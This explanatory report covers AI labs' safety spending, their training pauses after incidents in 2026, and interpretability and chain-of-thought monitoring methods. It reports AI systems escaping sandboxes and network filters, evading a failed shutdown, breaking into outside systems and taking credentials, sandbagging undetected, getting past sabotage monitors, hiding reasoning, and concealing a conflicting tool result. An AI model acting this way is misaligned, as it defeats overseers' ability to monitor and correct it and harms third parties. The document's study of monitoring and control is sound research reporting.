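All these measures depend on a given amount of compute, money or staff producing roughly the same amount of research from year to year. Automated research is making that much less reliable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum.

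The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22.50 an hour. They closed 97% of the gap between the starting method's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

The agents had about ten times as many working hours as the people, assuming a 40-hour week for each person, which favours the agents in the comparison. Anthropic also chose a problem with a measurable gap, so the agents could check whether an idea had worked. Much interpretability research has no such measure, and people have to judge whether an explanation is right. The result is therefore better evidence that AI can speed up well-defined safety experiments than that it can replace a safety team.

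Cheaper research can make a company's commitment to safety look larger or smaller than it is, depending on whether it is measured by compute or by total spending. Suppose a study once needed $1 million in salaries and $50,000 of compute, and AI agents can now do it for $100,000 of compute. The company now spends twice as much on compute but about 90% less in total for the same research.

Paper counts could also become misleading. If AI agents can run and write up small experiments cheaply, a company could publish ten times as many safety papers without learning ten times as much. Independent checks of the results would then be a more useful measure than the number of papers, but checking takes experts' time, and agents may not reduce the time needed.

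Automation also speeds up capability research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task under human oversight. If safety and capability research sped up at the same rate, their shares of compute might not change. But some safety work, such as a laboratory trial with human volunteers, can't go much faster, so companies would release more new models before it finished.

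## When safety work and commercial goals collided inside the companies, which gave way?

OpenAI's research on controlling future models gave way to commercial goals in 2023 and 2024, but in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed new models because of dangers that had already appeared. These cases show a company's priorities more clearly than its average spending does, because safety work and other plans were competing for the same chips or the same few weeks.

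To compare the cases fairly, we can ask the same questions about each: what the company promised, what it then did, who reported this, how the company replied, and what besides profit could explain it. The last question is usually the hardest to answer. A company might refuse chips to a safety team because it needs them to serve customers, because it wants them for capability research, or because its executives think the team's ideas are poor, and in each case the team ends up without the chips.

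### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to expand that research. A shortage of compute would therefore hurt this team more than one that mostly worked on theory.

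In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI. The company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

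The promise was vague, and the same source said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of compute by July 2023. The team could have read the promise in at least three ways:

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5% every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 170 |

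OpenAI refused the team's requests for chips while the team was still far below the promised 20% of compute, even on a generous reading. Those refusals are harder to explain than a low allocation in the first year. OpenAI could have given the team very little that year without breaking its word if it meant to leave most of the compute until the fourth year. It had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to one team, and expected other teams to contribute.

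Leike, who ran the safety research, wrote when he resigned that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute, according to The Decoder.

Other causes probably contributed. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it a larger share of compute, and he never returned to work. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. A power struggle could also leave a research team at a charity short of compute,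 so any part of the shortage it caused is not evidence about the effect of profit motives.

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and saying that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They gave more weight to rigorously testing models in development than to theories about making future ones safe. They may have sincerely believed that this would protect people better, and it is also what economic theory predicts a company with a product to sell would prefer.

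Nobody has published a record of which projects received the chips that Superalignment asked for. The case for blaming revenue would be strong if those chips served ChatGPT's customers, but it would fail if they went to another alignment project. The evidence that slow safety research gave way is therefore much better than the evidence about why it did.

### A disbanded team and shorter tests

In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded another team with a similar name, mission alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) linked this to the end of Superalignment.

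The likeness is mostly in the name. OpenAI created Mission Alignment in 2024 to explain the company's mission to the public and its own employees, according to a TechCrunch report that Ftrain quotes. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reports that the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and that Achiam said he would keep working towards it in his new role. Closing the team may have left fewer people whose job was to ask whether a product served the mission. But explaining a mission is different from researching how to control models, so the closure is poor evidence that OpenAI delayed safety research.

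Reports of shorter safety tests fit the commercial explanation better, because waiting for test results delays sales. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test some models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both accounts could be true. An automated test can run overnight and replace a week of someone's work, but a few days may not be enough for a biologist to think of new ways to get dangerous advice out of a model. To find out whether safety gave way to commercial goals, we'd need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped and whether the remaining ones missed more problems. Even if it did cut useful tests, that would mean less checking of finished models, not necessarily less research.

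### OpenAI's training pauses

Events in 2026 are the best evidence that safety can also come first. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Soon afterwards, early evidence suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing to release, might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules classify this ability as "Critical" and require stronger safeguards.

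On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results on tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If that hold began when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, it lasted just over five weeks.

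The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' capabilities outran its safety work. The company broadly kept that promise in this case. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the delay might be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

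It is less clear how much OpenAI sacrificed. OpenAI says the new security standards caused great cost and delays to its frontier research. But the pause affected only training, so customers could keep using its existing models, as tbreak points out. Altman still expected to launch new models soon and thought the pause would affect later ones, according to a Chinese business report, 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Astra itself went on sale on 3 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), 16 days after OpenAI announced the pause.

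Still, OpenAI was under financial pressure at the time. 刘 cites reports that its revenue had grown 18% in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it wasn't catching up with Anthropic. A company that cared only about the next quarter's growth would have had good reason to keep training.

Outsiders suggested other motives. 刘 quotes commenters who suspected marketing or thought a company might use safety to excuse a training run that was going badly. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release", tbreak reports. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was genuine but said more researchers would have left if OpenAI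 had not paused. If he is right, OpenAI also had a business reason to pause, because it needs those researchers to build its products.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI denied that its new measures were simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack and called them part of a wider tightening of standards. That is partly believable, since Astra's abilities were a separate reason to act. But OpenAI's announcement begins with the attack, so it seems unlikely that the pause would have come when it did without it.

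A month later, OpenAI paused again. On 20 September, an internal model got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot while trying to identify someone mentioned in a blog. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half more hours.

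OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Two outside groups, Model Evaluation and Threat Research and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in its systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

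The Wall Street Journal also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Shelving a model usually costs a company more than pausing training for a few days, because it has already paid for much of the work and gives up the sales. OpenAI still had other new models to offer, though. Its *Safety* page lists documents for GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

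### Anthropic and Meta

Four Anthropic models also broke into other organisations' real systems during safety tests in an outside company's environment, which allowed internet access by mistake. The tests lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. One model gained administrator access, collected passwords or similar credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic blamed the faulty environment and said it had found no evidence that the models were deliberately evading oversight.

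The company then suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises. This put caution ahead of speed, but it also interrupted some safety work, because companies use these tests to find out what damage their models could do.

Anthropic didn't match OpenAI's wider pause. Four days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic said in a report that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios. It had already weakened its earlier promise to pause. The two companies were competing for the same customers and preparing to sell shares, so their different choices suggest that commercial pressure doesn't determine a company's response, though the dangers they faced also differed.

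To guard against theft, Anthropic delayed training a new model. The delay partly protected the public, because thieves could strip a stolen model of its safeguards, but it also protected Anthropic's most valuable product from rivals. A company with no interest in safety might have made the same decision, so the delay is a weak test of Anthropic's priorities.

A better test is how Anthropic treats customers who break its rules, because blocking them immediately costs it money. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. If the share was the same in the first half, when revenue was $16.3 billion, these customers paid about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in those six months.

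Anthropic keeps earning money from customers while it investigates them for suspected violations, and it warns investors that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue. Some delay is reasonable, because blocking customers on suspicion would punish innocent ones and not every violation is dangerous. But the revenue gives Anthropic a clear financial reason to investigate slowly, so it would be worth tracking how long investigations take when sales are weak.

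Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns in 2026, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. The delay and his view are compatible if each company can fix its own problems before release. But a company trying to catch up with its rivals has a commercial reason to oppose such a slowdown, so his opinion is weaker evidence about safety than the delay.

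### Did it take an accident?

Most of the well-documented delays followed something that had already gone wrong.

| Decision | What came before it | What the company gave up | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack and evidence of Astra's hacking abilities | Two weeks of some training, and a longer hold on its largest run | Security, monitoring and alignment training |
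| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached an outside chatbot | 11 days of training and internal use | Security and monitoring |
| Anthropic's suspended exercises | Four models entered real systems | Some tests and higher-risk training | Preventing more break-ins |
| Anthropic's training delay | No incident that it linked to the delay | More than a month | Protection against theft |

An accident can make caution commercially necessary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A business is unlikely to give an agent access to its accounts or customer records if it thinks the agent might attack another company. A pause that prevents another accident can therefore protect sales.

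But the July 2026 accident also gave OpenAI new information. Before it, an executive there could reasonably have doubted that hundreds of agents would work together to attack another company. Afterwards, even a charity with no customers would have had good reason to stop and check its systems. We therefore can't tell from the order of events whether OpenAI was protecting its revenue or responding to what it had learned.

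A more useful test is whether companies act on warning signs before outsiders suffer any harm, and in a few cases they have. OpenAI put extra controls on Astra, which took no part in the Hugging Face attack, because of the results of its own tests. It had also paused internal access to a different model, which it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July, the day before it admitted responsibility for the attack. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and one of its executives called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic could still sell the safer version, so this cost the company less than holding the model back would have.

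These examples show that companies sometimes act before a public accident, though not necessarily early enough. Exame reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it should have reacted sooner to containment failures.

### Where the extra effort went

The pauses had much clearer benefits for security and monitoring than for slow research. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

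The overhead of about 20% applies only to the compute being monitored, but it can still exceed the compute a company uses for safety research. In a hypothetical company with 100 units of research compute, 40 might go to activity that needs monitoring. Monitoring would then take another 8 units, more than safety research would get if the company had been giving it 6. Whether safety research shrinks depends on where the 8 units come from, and it would lose nothing if the company took them from capability training.

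OpenAI's pause may even have delayed some safety research. Work involving Astra had to move into more secure environments before it could resume, and a significant amount was still waiting in August. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment work before capability research.

Similarly, Anthropic made a real sacrifice when it moved engineers from capability work to compliance, monitoring and safeguards teams, but those teams mostly protect existing models.

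OpenAI's alignment work is the main exception. During the pause, the company applied alignment training at more stages and improved how it detects unsafe behaviour. It then tested the models on tasks based on the Hugging Face attack, some of them so hard that a model might cheat. OpenAI reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These are the company's own tests in a simulated environment, and Astra might behave differently in real use.

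OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to several long-running research projects. If that is accurate, slow alignment research continued through years of commercial pressure and was used in a product. A two-week pause couldn't have produced the research, but it gave OpenAI time to apply it more widely. The work also had commercial value, because a model that doesn't attack other companies is much easier to sell.

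OpenAI may need longer-term research even to keep its monitoring useful. It relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) warns that this is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. If he is right, a company that puts its safety effort into running more monitors and too little into inventing better ones will get less protection for its money over time.

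He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models responsibly at full speed for much longer. He admits this even though his employer profits from faster progress. But in the same essay he says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A dispute over one model can therefore gain safety work several weeks without changing the company's direction.

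### How far to trust the witnesses

People who leave a company have their own interests. A researcher who lost an argument about priorities may sincerely overestimate the importance of the research. Employees who stay may fear for their jobs, and executives want the company to look safe to customers and successful to investors.

According to Kahn, employees leaving OpenAI in 2024 had to sign an agreement that let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing it. Because criticising OpenAI could cost them a lot of money, former employees who did so are more believable, and the silence of others is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

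Departures without a stated reason are much weaker evidence. By August 2026, OpenAI had recently lost Achiam; Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios calls these departures significant. They could reflect frustration with the company, but experienced safety researchers also get attractive offers elsewhere.

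Jacob Coxon said he left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that the company and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity, according to Hindustan Times. His account concerns risk and doesn't establish that Anthropic had refused money or compute for safety research. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build ever more powerful AI. Someone who wants a ban may think that no safety budget would be large enough. Leike's complaint is much more relevant to budgets, because he described a particular team that couldn't get enough compute.

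Nolan also spoke to three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety. Rapid growth, which depends on revenue and investment, could plausibly weaken that culture. But charities often lose some of their early character as they grow too, and a culture can change without any cut in research.

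Successes are much harder to find than departures, because a manager who protects a research team's chips before a launch has little reason to announce it. One decision that did become public was OpenAI's choice to hide the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. Pachocki says the company did this mainly so that nobody would later have an incentive to train the reasoning to look good, which could have made it useless for monitoring. He adds that hiding it also made it harder for rivals to train their own models on o1-preview's output. The decision served both safety and profit, and researchers were still using the reasoning for monitoring two years later.

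## How does a system that explains another model's decisions work, and can it be trusted?

One of the four main ways to explain another model's decisions is to read the reasoning it writes out, as OpenAI's monitors do. All four can produce convincing reasons. To test whether those reasons are faithful, researchers change something, such as a detail of the input or a pattern inside the model, and check whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. In one of the strongest recent tests, the decision changed as implied in 54% to 70% of cases, depending on the model.

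| Design | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stand-in model | The complex model's inputs and decisions | A weight for each input | Running the complex model many times |
| Reasons written afterwards | The case and the decision | A paragraph of reasons | One extra answer |
| Tools that read internal activity | Numbers from inside the model | Features, words or sentences | Training the tool and interpreting its output |
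| Monitors of written reasoning | The model's reasoning and actions | A warning or an all-clear | Running a second model beside the first |

### A simple copy of a complex model

Older explanation systems fit a simpler model to the complex model's behaviour without examining its internal workings. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a widely used version, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in 2016. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. LIME makes thousands of copies of the application, altering details such as income or postcode, and runs the bank's model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. A large weight on income in that formula means that, for applications like this one, changing the income tends to change the decision.

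SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. Suppose an average applicant has a 50% chance of approval. Considering one applicant's income alone cuts the chance to 40%, considering her postcode alone cuts it to 30%, and considering both cuts it to 10%. Income removes 10 percentage points if we consider it first and 20 if we consider it second, so its share of the drop is the average, 15 points. Postcode removes 20 or 30, so its share is 25.

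Two inputs give only four combinations to check, but 20 give more than a million, so SHAP usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. Both methods work without access to the model's inner workings, which is convenient for outsiders, but they can't show what happens inside the model.

### Agreement on 950 of 1,000 applicants

A stand-in can copy a model's decisions very well and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose the bank's model rejects everyone from certain postcodes and approves everyone else. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a stand-in that rejects anyone earning less than $30,000. Most of the poorer applicants live in the rejected postcodes, so the two usually agree:

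| | Model rejects (listed postcode) | Model approves (other postcode) |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in rejects (low income) | 275 | 25 |
| Stand-in approves (higher income) | 25 | 675 |

The stand-in and the model agree on 275 + 675 = 950 of the 1,000 applicants. A stand-in that approved everybody would still agree with the model on 700, so 950 is less impressive than it sounds. More importantly, the model doesn't use income, so the stand-in's income-based explanation is wrong for all 275 applicants whom both reject.

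The analyst can find the mistake by changing one input at a time. If she changes only the postcode of those 275 applicants, the model approves them all, but the stand-in still rejects them all. If she raises only their incomes, the model still rejects them all, but the stand-in approves them all. In both tests, agreement between the model and the stand-in on these applicants falls from 100% to zero.

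LIME and SHAP also vary the inputs, so they would probably catch this mistake if they varied income and postcode separately. But changing inputs can mislead too. An altered application may combine details that no real applicant would have, and the model may process it unusually. The model might also infer where someone lives from the nearest bank branch. If the analyst changes only the postcode, the decision may then stay the same, and she may wrongly conclude that location doesn't matter. Changing the model's internal pattern for location partly avoids this problem, because it can be done whichever input the pattern came from.

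### Reasons written after the decision

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences. A bank can give it the application and the decision and ask for the reasons, for the cost of one extra answer. An explanation from a separate model is a guess, because that model has only the application and the decision to work from. The bank can instead ask the model that made the decision, but that model also writes its explanation as new text, which may leave out what determined the decision.

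OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives some evidence of such omissions. Researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, and a monitor tried to work out what the models had done. The monitor improved more when it could read the reasoning behind the answers than when it saw only the answers. OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming in what they tell users, although it tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary.

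A model's answer can mislead readers about where it came from. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would naturally assume that the number came from the tool.

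### Looking inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few patterns, called features, each with its own strength. The features come from a large dictionary it learned from other activations. Researchers, or another AI system, then work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to chocolate in recipes. Applying the dictionary takes only simple arithmetic, but interpreting the features can take a lot of work, and the dictionary may lack a feature for the concept that matters.

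An attribution graph estimates how strongly each feature contributed to a particular answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate the rigged tool. They found that the model had worked out a number ending in 91 while reading the question. When it wrote its reply, the feature for that number outweighed a feature for the 92 in the tool's result. This explains the reply much better than the reply's own text did, but someone has to trace the connections and judge which ones matter.

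### Turning activity into sentences

Activation oracles let researchers ask questions about a model's internal activity in plain English. Karvonen and colleagues introduced them in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They train a slightly adjusted copy of the model to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. The researchers take activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model, and put the two options in both orders in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

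A correct answer from an activation oracle doesn't necessarily explain the other model's decision. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether an oracle can put it into words, so a concept may be present even if the oracle doesn't mention it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles with a simple method, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction.

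Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, need no question. They use two adapted copies of the model under study:

1. Researchers extract an activation from the model.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns it into a short text.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recreate the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a close match, and also teaches the reconstructor to make closer matches.

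The researchers measure success with the score

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are average squared distances from the original activation. If guessing the average activation gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

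A high score means the text carries information about the activation, but individual claims in it may still be false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers also prepared the verbalizer with summaries in which Claude imagined what a language model would be processing, which they acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

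The autoencoders are expensive to train and use. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 advanced chips, or 576 chip-hours. That would be about $1,700 at a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, but the researchers warn that the cost may be prohibitive for frontier models. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens. Researchers therefore usually have to choose which parts to examine.

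### Testing the sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some explanations by editing them. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the autoencoder's explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random change had less effect.

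This is good evidence that the explanation identified a cause, because the edit altered a reason for the answer rather than the answer itself. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model. In another experiment, they edited an explanation to change the planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked only about half the time.

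They also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They examined explanations for 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any explanation referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method flagged only two of 50 real coding conversations, and both were about designing tests.

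Nobody can check directly whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers changed the conditions and looked for the expected effects. When they made the prompts in 11 sets of tests more realistic, the rate of flags fell or stayed the same. The rates are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one. On one test, the method flagged fewer conversations than the model's written remarks did, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long answer.

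Explanations can be checked more firmly on a model with a planted hidden objective, because researchers know the right answer. One test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents then investigated the model. Agents with the new autoencoder could identify the root cause of its behaviour even without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the new tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found, and it gave no benefit when they could search the documents used in the earliest stage of training.

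### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether concepts that they could read inside Claude models actually affected the answers. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes an activation and gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, it calculates

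word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activation. J is the effect of a small change in h on the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts so that the lens picks up concepts the model could mention in many settings. W converts the final layer into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

In one experiment, researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

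They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, and chose the replacement concepts at random from the same category. The new concept's answer became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. That is far too often to be luck, but the swap still failed in 30% to 46% of trials. In those trials, the model may also have represented the concept in another form, or the lens may have captured it poorly.

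The pattern for "spider" might have already contained some information about the answer "8", so swapping it could have replaced the answer rather than the concept used to reach it. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model used the concept before working out the answer.

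In a further test with 90 questions, the researchers identified each concept without using the lens, then split its pattern into a part the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although that part made up only about 10% to 15% of the pattern's variation. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the readable part in later layers.

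Using passages in Spanish and other languages, researchers found that the lens can display a concept that doesn't affect what the model does. The lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often whether the model was naming the language, choosing a famous author who wrote in it, or continuing the passage. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A lens might similarly show "postcode" while a model assessed a loan application, even if the postcode had no effect on the decision.

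The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to name. Outsiders can test the method on public models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* attempts to reproduce a small example on one of them. Most of the evidence for the lens and the natural language autoencoders still comes from their developers.

### Reading the reasoning a model writes

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model that reads the written reasoning of the model under study and predicts whether that model is doing something of interest, such as cheating on a task. Korbak (2025) argues in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that this works because current models have to write down their reasoning to solve difficult problems, and because they struggle to leave information out even when told to.

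Neither reason is sure to last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several rival companies and other organisations, calls written reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity for safety. Training could teach models to write reasoning that merely looks good, which is the danger OpenAI had in mind when it hid o1-preview's reasoning. The reasoning could also gradually stop being readable English.

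In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning. Some change one thing about a task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell why the answer changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether a monitor can identify which one the model followed. The rest check whether a monitor can predict a property of the result that researchers can measure separately, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

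*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these tests, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but clears none of the others, so it scores 0.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better in almost every test than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. They also did better when the reasoning was longer. In two large training runs, more reinforcement learning didn't noticeably make the models harder to monitor. However, monitors did very poorly on a test of whether a model was changing its judgement to please the user. OpenAI also found that a small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute.

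Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's fuller safety document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

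These results show that Astra can sometimes hide what it is doing, but not that it often does so in normal use. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that it drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But if the monitors in that simulation relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because they missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that not observing failures doesn't show that the model is reliable.

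OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, attributes the decline partly to the way models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages during training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning free from pressure.

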